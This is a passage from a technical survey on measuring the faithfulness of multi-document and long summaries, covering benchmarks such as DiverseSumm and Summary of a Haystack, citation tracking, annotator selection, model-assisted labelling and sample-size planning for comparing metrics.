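They contrast this with majority voting, but the two can give the same answer. Suppose seven critics like the plot and three dislike it. If the system adds up the distances, "positive" has a total of 3 and "negative" a total of 7, so it chooses "positive" and omits the view of the three critics. Under the whole-set rule, "Seven of ten critics liked the plot" would be a more faithful summary.

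### DiverseSumm

DiverseSumm tests whether models can summarise the differences between real news articles. Huang, Laban and colleagues (*Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, 2023) collected 245 stories, mostly from March 2023, with ten articles each. They used GPT-3.5 to write questions about each story and extract the answers from every article. They kept questions that had varied answers and were answered in at least 30% of the articles, and people checked the results. On average, a story has 2.5 questions and a question has 3.4 distinct groups of answers.

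Four models then had to summarise only the diverse and conflicting information. Annotators applied the any-source rule, counting a sentence as faithful if at least one of the ten articles supported it. They measured coverage by checking how many of the reference answers appeared in the summary.

| Model | Faithful sentences | Reference answers covered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, long input | 98.4% | 35.7% |
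| GPT-4 | 95.6% | 36.6% |
| LongChat-7B | 92.5% | 30.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 78.4% | 13.4% |

The high faithfulness scores are little evidence that the summaries represent the disagreements well, because a summary that presents one side of every dispute as fact could score 100%. The low coverage scores show that even the best models left out more than 60% of the answers.

The any-source rule also suits this task poorly, because the prompt asked the models to explain how the articles differ, and no single article supports a sentence such as "Sources disagree about the effect of a price cap". Annotators rejected so few sentences that they must either have accepted such statements anyway or seen few of them.

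Huang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 as a judge by having it compare pairs of summaries, then swapping their order. On faithfulness, its answers were consistent only 62% of the time. It favoured whichever summary came second in 13% of cases and the first in 1%. On coverage, it was consistent 60% of the time and favoured whichever came second in 18% of cases. Running every comparison in both orders reduces this bias, but it cost about $200 for each pair of models.

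To test for a length bias, the researchers repeated the full text of each summary, which doubled its length without adding information. When GPT-4 rated summaries one at a time, it scored the original higher for faithfulness in 41% of cases and the doubled version higher in 21%. Its ratings therefore favored the shorter text on balance, but they were also unstable, since both versions had the same content.

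When GPT-4 compared a summary with a version that repeated the same text, it almost always rated the two as equal. Huang and colleagues conclude that pairwise comparison greatly reduces the length bias. This test is too easy a case to prove that, because a judge that sees both versions can notice the repetition. Comparing two different summaries of different lengths would be a better test.

No method agreed closely with the human judgments of faithfulness. Comparing pairs in both orders did best, with a Kendall's tau of 0.27, followed by single ratings on a five-point scale, at 0.21. In both cases, GPT-4 saw the whole summary but only one article at a time, which doesn't match the any-source rule that the annotators used. If a summary has ten sentences and each comes from a different article, every article supports only a tenth of it, so a judge could give a faithful summary ten low ratings.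 Applying the rule correctly requires checking each sentence against each article.

GPT-3.5 could read all ten articles at once, but its tau ranged from −0.12 to 0.16. These judges are from 2023, and newer models handle long inputs better. However, changing the model would not remove the mismatch between the judge's input and the annotators' rule.

GPT-4's summaries referred to articles by number, but the judge didn't see the numbers, so it couldn't check a sentence beginning "Article 3 reports". Huang and colleagues blame this for some of GPT-4's low scores.

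More recent models still seem to be less faithful than people on this material. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* compares GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two open models with human writers. On 24 DiverseSumm stories, crowd workers rated the faithfulness of the original references 0.32 points higher than the models' average on a five-point scale. That comparison is puzzling, because the references that Huang and colleagues published are questions and answers rather than summaries. People also wrote new summaries of the same stories without AI tools, and had up to two hours for each. These scored 0.38 points higher than the models and are better evidence, although 24 stories is a small sample.

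### Planting known facts in synthetic documents

In *Summary of a Haystack*, Laban, Fabbri and colleagues (2024) generated their documents with a language model, so they did not have to find out which facts each one contained, as they would have with real articles. The model first invented subtopics for a topic, such as stress management for the topic of three students preparing for an exam. It then wrote several specific facts, called insights, for each subtopic. Finally, it wrote 100 documents of about 750 words, each containing a chosen set of insights.

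The researchers therefore know which documents contain each insight, and they made sure each insight appears in at least five. The ten document collections, five of conversations and five of news, average 93,000 tokens each. Each of the 92 tasks is to write a bulleted summary of one subtopic, with citations. The prompt gives the number of bullets, which equals the number of insights on that subtopic.

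Coverage is 100 for an insight that the summary fully includes, 50 for one it partly includes and 0 for one it omits. The citation score is the F1 of the cited documents, which combines precision (the share of cited documents that contain the insight) with recall (the share of documents containing the insight that the summary cites). The joint score multiplies coverage by the citation score for each insight, then averages the results.

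| Insight | Coverage | Cited documents that are correct | Correct documents that are cited | Citation F1 | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute breaks after 25 minutes of study | 100 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 5 | 29 | 29 |
| Using the Calm app for 15 minutes each morning | 50 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 6 | 73 | 36.5 |
| Ten minutes of deep breathing before bed | 0 | – | – | – | 0 |

The summary's coverage is 50, its citation score is 51 (the average for the two insights it includes) and its joint score is 21.8.

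Neither score measures faithfulness directly. The example summary also has a bullet about the importance of a structured schedule, which matches none of the three insights. That bullet takes a place that a correct insight could have filled but has no other effect on the score. An invented detail added to an otherwise correct bullet might not lower the score.

The citation score may also be stricter than necessary for a reader who wants to verify a statement. If five documents contain an insight and the summary cites only one of them, the reader can confirm the statement, but the F1 is only 33. The full list matters more when a statement depends on how many sources agree, as in "Most reports say 12".

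The table shows three models and an estimate of human performance based on ten summaries written by two people. They received only the relevant documents because reading all 100 would take too long.

| Summariser | Documents given | Coverage | Citation | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | all | 66.1 | 16.2 | 11.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | all | 76.2 | 22.3 | 18.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | all | 70.0 | 51.0 | 37.8 |
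| GPT-4o | relevant only | 76.6 | 54.6 | 43.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | relevant only | 81.4 | 50.7 | 42.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | relevant only | 67.6 | 64.1 | 44.6 |
| People | relevant only | 74.5 | 73.9 | 56.1 |

Given the same documents, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o included more of the insights than people did. The models were much worse at citing the sources of those insights, especially when given all 100 documents. Document order also affected their scores, as it can for judges. These models date from 2024, so the scores are out of date, but it is worth testing whether newer models still find facts better than they cite the sources.

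Synthetic documents also make automatic scoring fairly reliable. GPT-4o's coverage judgments correlated at 0.72 with human annotators' judgments, which correlated at 0.77 with each other. Scoring 200 summaries cost $6.90 with GPT-4o and $325 with human annotators. However, the documents contain no contradictory insights, so the benchmark can't be used to test how a summariser or a metric handles conflicting death tolls.

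### What a 75% hallucination rate means

Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, used the same synthetic documents to study hallucination. They built sets of 2, 3, 4, 5 and 10 documents and asked five models to summarise one subtopic at a time, without specifying how many bullet points to write. They reported that up to 45% of the content was hallucinated in summaries of news and up to 75% in summaries of conversations.

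These figures are the average share of bullets that match none of the reference insights on the requested subtopic. The judge, GPT-4o-mini, never compares the bullets with the documents. Suppose the reference insights are the study breaks and the Calm app, and a model writes five bullets:

- One student takes a five-minute break after every 25 minutes of study.
- One student uses the Calm app for 15 minutes each morning.
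- One student makes flash cards for history.
- Students deal with stress in different ways.
- One student has stopped drinking coffee.

If the documents mention the flash cards under a different subtopic and never mention coffee, only the last bullet is unfaithful. The bullet about flash cards is off topic, and the one about different ways of dealing with stress is true but vague. The hallucination rate is still 3 out of 5, or 60%, although only 20% of the bullets are unfaithful. Repeating a correct insight could raise the rate further, since the metric pairs each bullet with one insight.

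Belem and colleagues manually checked more than 700 bullets against sets of two documents and sorted the errors into four types. The table combines their results for the five models on news, calculated from the percentages for each model. Some bullets have more than one type of error.

| Type of error | Share of 218 errors | Unfaithful? |
|---|---|---|
| True but uninformative, such as a restatement of the subtopic | 61% | no |
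| Against the instructions, such as off topic or redundant | 56% | not necessarily |
| Distorted detail, such as one person's opinion presented as general | 22% | yes |
| Fabrication | 3% | yes |

Even if no bullet had both a distortion and a fabrication, only about a quarter of the errors would be unfaithful. If the same mix applied at the highest news rate of 45%, about 12% of the bullets would be unfaithful, which is still a serious problem but much lower than the headline figure.

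Hallucination rates also depend on the choice of rule. In a second version of the task, where the models had to include only insights that at least two documents share, the rates rose by an average of 10 points for news and 4 points for conversations. However, depending on the model, 59% to 67% of the errors in the manual analysis were insights that the documents did not share. A bullet with such an insight breaks the instruction but is faithful under the any-source rule.

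The 75% figure for conversations also depends on counting partial matches as correct. Changing this choice moved the conversation results by about 30%, compared with less than 5% for news. Conversation bullets probably match the references less exactly because they contain fewer names and numbers.

The hallucination rate changed by no more than 5 points for most models as the number of documents rose from 2 to 10. However, larger sets contain more reference insights, so a vague bullet has more chances to match one, which could hide an increase in invented content.

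Belem and colleagues also asked models to summarize subtopics that fitted the general theme but did not appear in the documents. The correct response was "No insights found". GPT-3.5 wrote a summary anyway up to 79% of the time, and GPT-4o up to 44%. Llama 3.1 70B did best, declining in 71% of the news cases. Models generally declined less often when they had more documents.

This test is useful because it needs no list of reference insights and the correct answer is always the same. It is a more extreme version of TofuEval's use of marginal topics. But a model that fails the test hasn't necessarily made anything up, since it may have written true statements about a neighbouring subtopic. Checking the summaries against the documents would distinguish made-up statements from true ones that don't follow the instruction.

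### Repeated facts and citations

Several articles on one event usually repeat the same facts. A summary should state each fact once, but a reader may still want to know how many sources support it. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, presents a system called CAMS that keeps track of this while it writes a summary:

1. A language model splits each document into short claims and copies a supporting quotation for each one.
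2. A program finds the quotation in the document and drops the claim if it can't.
3. The system groups equivalent claims from different documents, keeping the locations of all their quotations. An NLI model has to confirm that the claims entail each other, because "30 killed" and "47 killed" look very similar to an embedding model.
4. An NLI model looks for contradictions between groups.
5. A language model writes the summary from selected groups and ends every sentence with their identifiers.
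6. A checker tests each sentence against the cited quotations and repairs or removes those that fail.

This guarantees provenance, meaning that every summary sentence can be traced to specific passages, but a sentence may still be unfaithful if those passages don't support it. In a manual check, 10% of the extracted claims did not follow from their quotations, and 12% had an error in the context the model added, such as a wrong time or place.

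Guan tested attribution on 450 statements that each have support in at least two MultiNews articles. CAMS found 64% of the supporting sources with 75% precision, compared with 38% and 61% for Attribute First, an earlier system that selects passages before writing. Without the grouping step, CAMS found only 31% of the sources, so most of its advantage comes from recognising that different articles state the same fact.

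The groups could also help to check a statement like "Most reports say 12", but their counts would often be too low because the system fails to join 21% of equivalent claims. Articles also aren't always independent sources. Ten newspapers that print the same agency report provide one piece of evidence, and a metric that favors repeated facts would give that report too much weight.

CAMS scored 0.91 on AlignScore for MultiNews, compared with 0.85 for Attribute First. The difference is weak evidence that CAMS is more faithful, because metrics agree with human labels at close to chance level on that dataset. In Guan's human evaluation, which is more useful, annotators found that the cited text fully supported 89% of claims from CAMS, 82% from Attribute First and 68% from a language model that cited whole passages. They took an average of 9 seconds to check each claim from CAMS and 31 seconds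 to check each claim with passage citations.

These percentages measure whether the citations support the claims, which differs from faithfulness in two ways. The annotators saw only the cited text, so they rejected a claim if its support was elsewhere in the article. They also couldn't see any contradicting text, so this kind of check can't replace a search for conflicts. For example, "12 people died" would pass with a quotation from one of the articles that report 12, even if another article reports 10.

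### Finding the conflicts

One of Guan's examples comes from articles about a drug recall. According to one article, the company said an impurity came from an outside supplier, but according to another, investigators traced it to the company's own plant in Ohio. A language model that summarised the articles directly mentioned only the supplier. One article supports that sentence, so it would pass the any-source rule, but a reader would miss the more damaging explanation.

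Guan measured how often summaries report conflicts between sources, using all 245 DiverseSumm stories. A conflict counts as reported if the summary gives both sides and attributes each to a document that states it. Of the conflicts that two annotators had identified, CAMS reported 61%, Attribute First 22% and the plain language model 18%.

Part of this gap may come from the instructions. CAMS has a fixed policy of presenting both sides, while the plain model received a general request for a summary with citations. The comparison would have been fairer if the plain model had also been asked to report disagreements, as in the work of Huang and colleagues. The paper also reports that CAMS attributed the sides of a conflict with 73% accuracy. This figure is hard to interpret because a conflict counts as reported only if its sides are correctly attributed.

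The conflict detector in CAMS misses many conflicts. In tests on MultiNews, its first step, which selects pairs of claims that might conflict, kept 85% of the real conflicts. The NLI model then recognised 65% of the conflicts among the selected pairs, and 81% of the pairs it flagged were real conflicts. Guan reports a final F1 of 72%, but that figure covers only the NLI step. If the conflicts lost in the first step are included, the detector finds about 55% of the real conflicts (0.85 × 0.65) and its F1 is about 66%.

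Search is a major difficulty for other models as well. Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, tested 14 open models on pairs of texts about the same subject, including news articles and peer reviews. The best model, Gemma-4-31B, had an F1 of 87% when deciding whether two given clauses conflicted, but only 49% when it had to find all the conflicting clauses in two full texts.

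Some of that drop comes from the scoring, which requires the model to copy the right clauses almost word for word. In 23% of a sample of its errors across all the extraction tasks, the model found relevant content but copied the wrong stretch of text or changed it. The labels also come from language models, and people agreed with 83% of the conflict labels they checked. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that finding the two sides of a conflict is harder than recognising that there is one.

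The same study shows why similarity search can miss a contradiction. For each sentence in one text, Hossain and Karmaker retrieved the most similar sentences from the other. The right sentence ranked first for 63% of matching facts but only 37% of conflicts, and it was in the top five for 92% and 80%. A metric that retrieves one sentence per document is therefore much more likely to find support than contradiction.

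A checker for summaries of several sources could use this result by continuing to search the other documents after finding support in one. It would retrieve about five sentences from each and mark the summary sentence as "contested" if any of them contradicts it. For ten articles, this adds 45 comparisons per summary sentence, which is few enough to run with a small NLI model. If the search finds 80% of contradictions and the NLI model detects 65% of those, as in the two studies, the checker would catch only about half of them, so a sentence without the mark could still be in dispute.

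## Collecting human judgments of long summaries

Choosing a metric for summaries unlike those in any existing benchmark requires new human labels, but few researchers collect them. *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 162 papers on summaries averaging at least 150 words. In 73% of them, no one had evaluated the models' long summaries by hand. Of the other 44 papers, only 12 reported how well their annotators agreed, and two released the raw judgments.

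### The unit of judgment

In 37 of those 44 papers, annotators judged each summary as a whole. Krishna and colleagues compared this with judging it clause by clause, using 120 summaries of science fiction stories from SQuALITY and medical papers from PubMed. One group of annotators rated whole summaries. Another marked each clause as supported or not, and the share of supported clauses became the summary's score. For the stories, the standard deviation between annotators on a 100-point scale was 18.5 when they rated whole summaries and 6.8 when they judged clauses. For the medical papers, it was 11.8 and 7.3.

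Part of this drop comes from how the scores are calculated. If two annotators each flag two of a summary's 20 clauses, both give it a score of 90, even if they flagged completely different clauses. Agreement on individual clauses is a better test, and Fleiss' kappa for those judgments was 0.74 for the stories and 0.53 for the papers. Clause judgments also show where the errors are, and anyone can later combine them into a mean, a minimum or a count.

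A strict yes-or-no label for the whole summary can become useless when summaries are long. In *FABLES* (Kim, Chang and colleagues, 2024), readers checked 130 book summaries claim by claim and found only four in which every claim was fully supported. A strict label would leave only those four as faithful summaries for measuring false alarms.

Having people judge each sentence is a common compromise, but errors can be easy to miss in a dense sentence, as they are in a long summary. Zhang, Feng and Zhou repeated their test of averaging within single sentences, using TofuEval and MSumBench. For every judge they tried, people's labels for a sentence correlated better with the mean of the judge's scores for its claims than with the minimum. Judge errors could explain some of this, but a manual check also found unsupported claims in sentences that people had accepted.

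If a language model splits the summary into claims, someone has to check the split. GPT-4 extracted the claims for *FABLES*. It added nothing in a sample of 100 claims, but it dropped 3.8% of the sentences in another sample, mostly generic ones.

### Choosing the annotators

Krishna and colleagues screened candidates with clauses from human-written summaries, after altering half of the clauses by swapping a name or adding a negation. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing site, got 62% right, although all of them had high approval ratings. Freelancers from Upwork with professional writing experience got 90%.

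*STORYSUMM* (Subbiah, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap on 96 summaries of short stories. Mechanical Turk workers accepted 97% of the summaries, Upwork freelancers 64% and the researchers themselves 45%.

Crowd workers can also miss obvious errors. In *Real-World Summarization*, Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025) paid 124 workers to mark errors in hotel highlights, which are very short summaries of a hotel's description. Each worker also got two attention checks with obvious errors, such as a Dubai hotel with views across the Hudson River. Only 24% passed, although they were offered a bonus for doing so.

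Experts then reviewed 60 of the marked spans and found no error in 32. The problem was worse for longer descriptions, probably because workers marked statements whose evidence they couldn't find quickly. The whole exercise cost almost £800.

Some crowds miss errors and others flag errors that aren't there, so no standard correction will fix the labels afterwards. Attention checks should therefore include both planted errors and correct statements whose evidence is deep in the source. The correct statements would catch annotators who flag any claim they can't find evidence for.

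The table compares four datasets whose annotators had different kinds of preparation.

| Dataset | Sources | Summaries | Annotators | Judgments per unit | Pay | Agreement on units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongEval | stories, medical papers | 120 | screened freelancers | 3 | about $15 to $16.50 an hour | kappa 0.74 and 0.53 |
| LongSciVerify | 30 scientific papers | 90 | clinicians, science graduates | 3 | none | alpha 0.76 and 0.54 |
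| FABLES | 26 books | 130 | people who had read the book | 1 | $40 per summary | kappa 0.62 on 115 claims |
| StorySumm | 32 short stories | 96 | freelancers | 3 | about $3 per summary | kappa 0.85 |

Bishop et al. had volunteer colleagues annotate LongSciVerify. The 270 annotated summaries reported in the paper are 90 summaries, each annotated by three people. Annotators agreed more on summaries of medical papers than on summaries of arXiv papers. The medical annotators were qualified or nearly qualified clinicians, while the arXiv annotators had degrees in a physical science, but not necessarily in physics, the subject of most of the arXiv papers. Noisy text in the arXiv collection may also have contributed to the difference.

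These alphas are not comparable with agreement on whole sources, because the annotators saw only snippets of each paper, which also limited how much their expertise could help. In one example, the summary says that a gene was detected in 98% of certain bacterial samples. The snippet supports the number but attributes it to "another study". The annotator accepted the sentence, although a reader of the summary would probably take 98% to be the paper's own result.

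Kim and colleagues avoided the long reading time by hiring people who had already read the books for pleasure. The books average 121,000 tokens, or roughly six hours of reading. Annotators received $200 for annotating five summaries of one book, which took about 11 hours. Annotating all 3,158 claims cost $5,200, or $1.65 each.

For two of the books, a second reader judged 115 of the same claims and agreed on 91%. Almost every other label comes from a single reader. The researchers also found 46 claims that appeared in both the first and last summaries an annotator judged, and the annotator gave each claim the same label both times. This shows that the annotators were consistent, but an annotator who misremembered the plot would also repeat the same label.

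A company could copy this method by asking the author of a report or the participants in a meeting to judge the summary. These judges would work fast, but they know things that aren't in the source. Someone who attended the meeting may accept a statement that is true but isn't in the transcript. Asking judges to quote the source for every "supported" verdict reduces this risk.

### How much of each summary to judge

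Researchers can save money by having annotators judge only a random part of each summary. When Krishna and colleagues kept only half of the clause judgments, the resulting scores still correlated with the full scores (Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89), but the standard deviation between annotators rose by 30% to 40%.

The correlation is high because each of the three annotators got a different random half of the clauses, so 87.5% of the clauses (1 − 0.5³) were judged by at least one annotator. The half scores are also part of the full scores they are compared with. In early trials, the correlation was lower when all three annotators judged the same half.

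Judging only part of each summary is enough to estimate a summariser's average share of supported clauses, but not to assign strict labels, because a single error would fall in the unjudged part too often. If three people each judged a different random half, nobody would see the error 12.5% of the time and only one person would see it 37.5% of the time. That rules out a majority vote, which would miss the error half the time.

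It also saves less than half of the time. Annotators need time to learn the source. In a related experiment, the median time per clause was 116 seconds for the first five clauses of a summary and 41 seconds overall. With a fixed budget, it is therefore usually better to judge every clause of a long summary than a few clauses from each of many sources.

### Help with finding evidence

Krishna and colleagues tested whether highlighting likely evidence in the source helps annotators. They gave annotators 50 altered and 50 unaltered clauses from summaries of stories. Some annotators saw no highlights, some saw highlights from SuperPAL, the best of eight matching algorithms, and some saw evidence that the researchers had picked by hand.

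| Highlights | Accuracy | Agreement (kappa) | Median seconds per clause | First five clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 0.71 | 41 | 116 |
| SuperPAL | 92% | 0.64 | 48 | 85 |
| Picked by hand | 92% | 0.63 | 40 | 60 |

Highlights sped up the start of the task but did not improve accuracy, even when people had picked them. The altered clauses contained fairly crude errors, so this result may not hold for subtle ones. Highlights may help least with unsupported clauses, where they matter most, because the source has no supporting passage to highlight. In a questionnaire, annotators reported having to search the whole document before they could be sure about such clauses.

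SuperPAL's top three sentences included the right one only 61% of the time, so an annotator who trusts the highlights will reject some clauses that the source supports. It is safest to have annotators read the source first, give them a keyword search, and offer highlights only as a shortcut to passages they remember.

### Errors that one group of annotators misses

High agreement doesn't mean that annotators have found all the errors. Subbiah and colleagues showed this by labelling the StorySumm summaries in three ways:

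- Three freelancers judged each sentence, and a summary counted as unfaithful if at least two of them flagged the same sentence.
- Three of the researchers judged whole summaries and discussed their disagreements.
- Three new freelancers judged whole summaries after reading a list of possible errors from GPT-4.

The researchers then merged the results, accepting every error from the first two methods and reviewing those from the third by hand. The merged labels mark 60 of the 96 summaries as unfaithful. The counts in the table come from the paper's percentages.

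| Method | Unfaithful summaries found (of 60) | Faithful summaries flagged (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| Freelancers, sentence by sentence | 35 | 0, by definition |
| Researchers, with discussion | 43 | 0, by definition |
| Freelancers with GPT-4's suggestions | 50 | 15 |

The sentence-by-sentence method had a kappa of 0.85 but missed 25 of the 60 unfaithful summaries. (The paper reports that it found two thirds of the errors, but 35 of 60 is 58%.) The researchers had agreed on only 46% of the summaries before their discussion, yet they found more of the unfaithful summaries. For example, only the third method caught the error in a summary where a man rejects a woman and calls her a Karen. In the story, the man's husband insults her.

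The overlap between two independent methods gives a rough estimate of how many unfaithful summaries both missed. The freelancers found 35 unfaithful summaries, and the researchers found 43, including 24 of the freelancers' 35. The researchers probably found about the same share of all unfaithful summaries, which gives a total of 43 × 35 / 24, or about 63. The two methods together found 54, so they missed about nine. The true total could be higher, because both groups tend to find the same easy errors.

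A majority rule makes such misses more likely. Suppose three annotators work independently, and each notices a subtle error half the time and wrongly flags 3% of correct clauses. The majority catches 50% of the errors, while at least one annotator catches 87.5%. But at least one annotator wrongly flags 8.7% of the correct clauses, compared with 0.3% for the majority. It is therefore best to collect every flag and have another person review each one.

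Reviewers need access to the whole source. In *FABLES*, annotators quoted evidence for most claims, but the quotations often lacked the context that someone who had not read the book would need. Reviewers should also keep the original labels, because agreement after a discussion does not show that the first judgments were reliable.

The choice of labels affects which metrics look good. Against the freelancers' labels, the best automatic method, which had GPT-4 check one claim at a time, had a balanced accuracy of 67.1%. It looked almost as good as the researchers, who scored 68.7%. Against the merged labels, the method scored 65.3% and the researchers 85.8%. This second gap overstates the researchers' advantage because the merged labels accept everything they flagged, but in the first comparison they clearly lost points for finding real errors that the freelancers had missed.

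### Letting a language model judge first

Reviewing a model's suggestions costs less than hiring a second group of annotators. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) tried this kind of review in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, using two sets of short news summaries, SummEval and QAGS-C. GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged every summary, gave a reason and quoted the first unsupported passage. Where either model's judgment differed from the original label, two of the researchers decided the case after reading the label and both models' answers.

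In SummEval, 242 of 1,600 summaries were in dispute, and the researchers reviewed the first 100.

| Who disagreed with the original label | Verdict of that model or models | Cases | Reviewers agreed with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | unfaithful | 34 | 34 |
| Both models | faithful | 29 | 21 |
| Gemini only | unfaithful | 25 | 20 |
| GPT only | unfaithful | 2 | 2 |
| One model | faithful | 10 | 1 |

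The reviewers accepted 56 of the 61 new errors that a model reported. They also cleared 22 summaries that the original annotators had rejected. The share of unfaithful summaries rose from 18.4% to 20.5%, but that figure includes only the reviewed cases. If the 142 unreviewed cases turned out the same way, the share would be 23.5%.

Many of these errors are probably real, since reviewers can easily check a specific passage in a short article. But no reviewers in the study judged the same cases without seeing the models' answers, so we can't tell which errors were real and which the reviewers wrongly accepted because of those answers.

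Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran such a comparison with 410 annotators who assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations. Without suggestions, a majority of annotators chose about 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had picked. With its suggestions on screen, they chose 81% to 87%. The suggestions did not save time. GPT-4's average F1 rose from 0.47 when evaluated against the unassisted labels to 0.79 against the assisted ones.

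Choosing themes is more subjective than checking facts, so the effect on faithfulness labels may be smaller, but it still exists. Most of the wrong labels in UniSumEval matched the verdict its annotators had seen, and in StorySumm, 15 of the 65 summaries that freelancers flagged with GPT-4's help were faithful. In one of these, GPT-4 suggested that a character was not the victim of a curse because the curse was on her father. The freelancers agreed, although the character says it cursed her too.

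Model-first review is also biased towards the models it evaluates. Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2% with the new labels. But nobody reviewed the summaries on which both models agreed with the original label, so when that label is wrong, the models' answers still count as correct. If the two reviewers could not agree, a majority of five votes decided the label, and two of those votes came from the models.

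It is safer for people to judge first without help, and for a model to suggest further errors afterwards. A reviewer then gets one list of all the flags without knowing which came from the model. Adding some false flags written in the same style shows how often the reviewer accepts a wrong suggestion. The model that makes the suggestions should not be one of the judges under test. Someone should also check a random sample of unflagged clauses.

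### How many summaries to label

Suppose a team wants to know which of two metrics has the higher balanced accuracy, and a difference of five points would matter. Both metrics judge the same summaries, half of which are faithful. The number of summaries needed is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² · (d − δ²) / δ²

where δ is the difference (0.05) and d is the share of summaries on which the two metrics give different verdicts. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level. The 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes as a common minimum.

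*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) works through a case with accuracies of 65% and 60%, where d is about 0.33. For these values, the formula gives 1,028. The table shows how this number changes, assuming the metrics differ by five points on both faithful and unfaithful summaries.

| Verdicts that differ | Unfaithful summaries | Wrong labels | Summaries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
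| 33% | 50% | none | 1,030 |
| 15% | 50% | none | 460 |
| 33% | 20% | none | 1,610 |
| 33% | 10% | none | 2,860 |
| 33% | 50% | 10% | 1,610 |

Uneven classes multiply the number needed by 1 / (4p(1 − p)), where p is the share of unfaithful summaries. A strict label would leave only four faithful summaries out of 130 in *FABLES*, and at that ratio the team would need about 8,600. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, a true gap of five points looks like four.

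Most existing datasets are far too small to reliably detect small differences. With d = 0.33 and balanced classes, the smallest difference we can reliably detect is about 11 points with 200 summaries and about 16 points with the 90 summaries in QMSum or MultiNews.

Standard calculators can understate the required sample size. Kotawala shows that three common tools or formulas give 515 instead of 1,028 if the user multiplies the result for two independent samples by one minus the correlation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) has a version of the formula for models whose answers vary from run to run, which suits LLM judges.

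If several summaries share a source, a common correction multiplies the required number of summaries, N, by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of summaries per source and r is the correlation between their results. With four summaries per source and r = 0.2, the team needs about 1,640 summaries instead of 1,030. The software library *evalci* (2026) can resample whole sources during analysis.

The same correction shows how much judging single sentences can save. If each summary comes from a different source and has 15 sentences, and r is 0.1, the multiplier is 2.4. The team then needs about 2,470 sentences, or 165 summaries, if half of the sentences are unfaithful. If 10% are unfaithful, which is more realistic, it needs about 460 summaries. However, the metric that is better at judging sentences may not be better at judging whole summaries.

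The team can run both metrics on unlabelled summaries to measure d before it pays anyone. It can also save money by labelling mainly the summaries on which the metrics disagree. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those summaries affect the difference only through the sizes of the two classes, which a random sample of about 100 is enough to estimate. In the first case in the table, this reduces the number of summaries to label from 1,030 to about 440, and the cost from about $41,000 to $18,000 at the *FABLES* price of $40 per summary. However, the labels suit only this pair of metrics, and a third metric would need labels for the summaries on which it disagrees with the other two.

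## Testing a metric without new human labels

Labelling enough long summaries to compare two metrics can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so it makes sense to check the metrics for obvious faults first. Two cheap tests use existing summaries. In a rewording test, a language model rewrites each summary without changing its meaning, and the metric's score should stay the same. In a planted-error test, someone deliberately adds an error to each summary, and the score should fall. Three hypothetical metrics show why both tests are needed.

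| Metric | Original summary | Reworded | With a planted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Jumpy | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Useful | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.35 |

A metric that returns 0.70 for every summary is worthless, but it gets a perfect result on the rewording test because its score never changes. The planted-error test can also mislead, since a metric can pass it only because any change of wording lowers its score.

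Failing these tests is more informative than passing them. A metric that fails the rewording test must depend on something besides faithfulness, and one that fails the planted-error test misses errors of that kind. Passing both doesn't show how often the metric would be right on ordinary summaries, because that depends on the errors summarisers really make.

### Rewording long summaries

In November 2025, Mujahid and colleagues ran a rewording test on three kinds of long source: science fiction stories (260 summaries), judgments of the European Court of Human Rights (351) and sets of computer-science papers (100 long answers to questions). GPT-4o edited every summary in seven separate ways: paraphrasing it, simplifying its sentences, swapping in synonyms, reducing the variety of its vocabulary, compressing it, rewriting it with logically equivalent negations, and adding an unrelated sentence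 from the source.

The six metrics include UniEval, a model that answers a yes-or-no question about the summary's consistency. The 7B version of MiniCheck received the whole document. The others used the embedding search from LongDocFACTScore, so an edit could also change which evidence the search found. The table gives average scores on the legal judgments, where the edits had the largest effects.

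| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Simplified | Synonyms | Less varied | Compressed | Negated | Source sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.83 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| SummaC, simple | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.48 |
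| SummaC, trained | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.23 |

Most edits barely change MiniCheck and UniEval scores. AlignScore drops by 0.14 when GPT-4o paraphrases a legal summary, so a system that copies legal phrases could score higher than an equally faithful one that explains them. BARTScore more than halves when the only change is replacing words with synonyms.

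Averages can also hide instability. If one summary's score rises by 0.2 and another's falls by 0.2, the average change is zero, although the metric may now rank the two in the opposite order. Mujahid and colleagues therefore also averaged the absolute changes. By that measure, AlignScore was the least stable metric on legal text and BARTScore the most stable. This doesn't show that BARTScore is reliable, because its scores start so close to zero that they have little room to fall. The trained version of SummaC has a similar problem on the stories. It gives the original summaries 0.23 and six of the seven edited versions 0.22 or 0.23, much like the constant metric.

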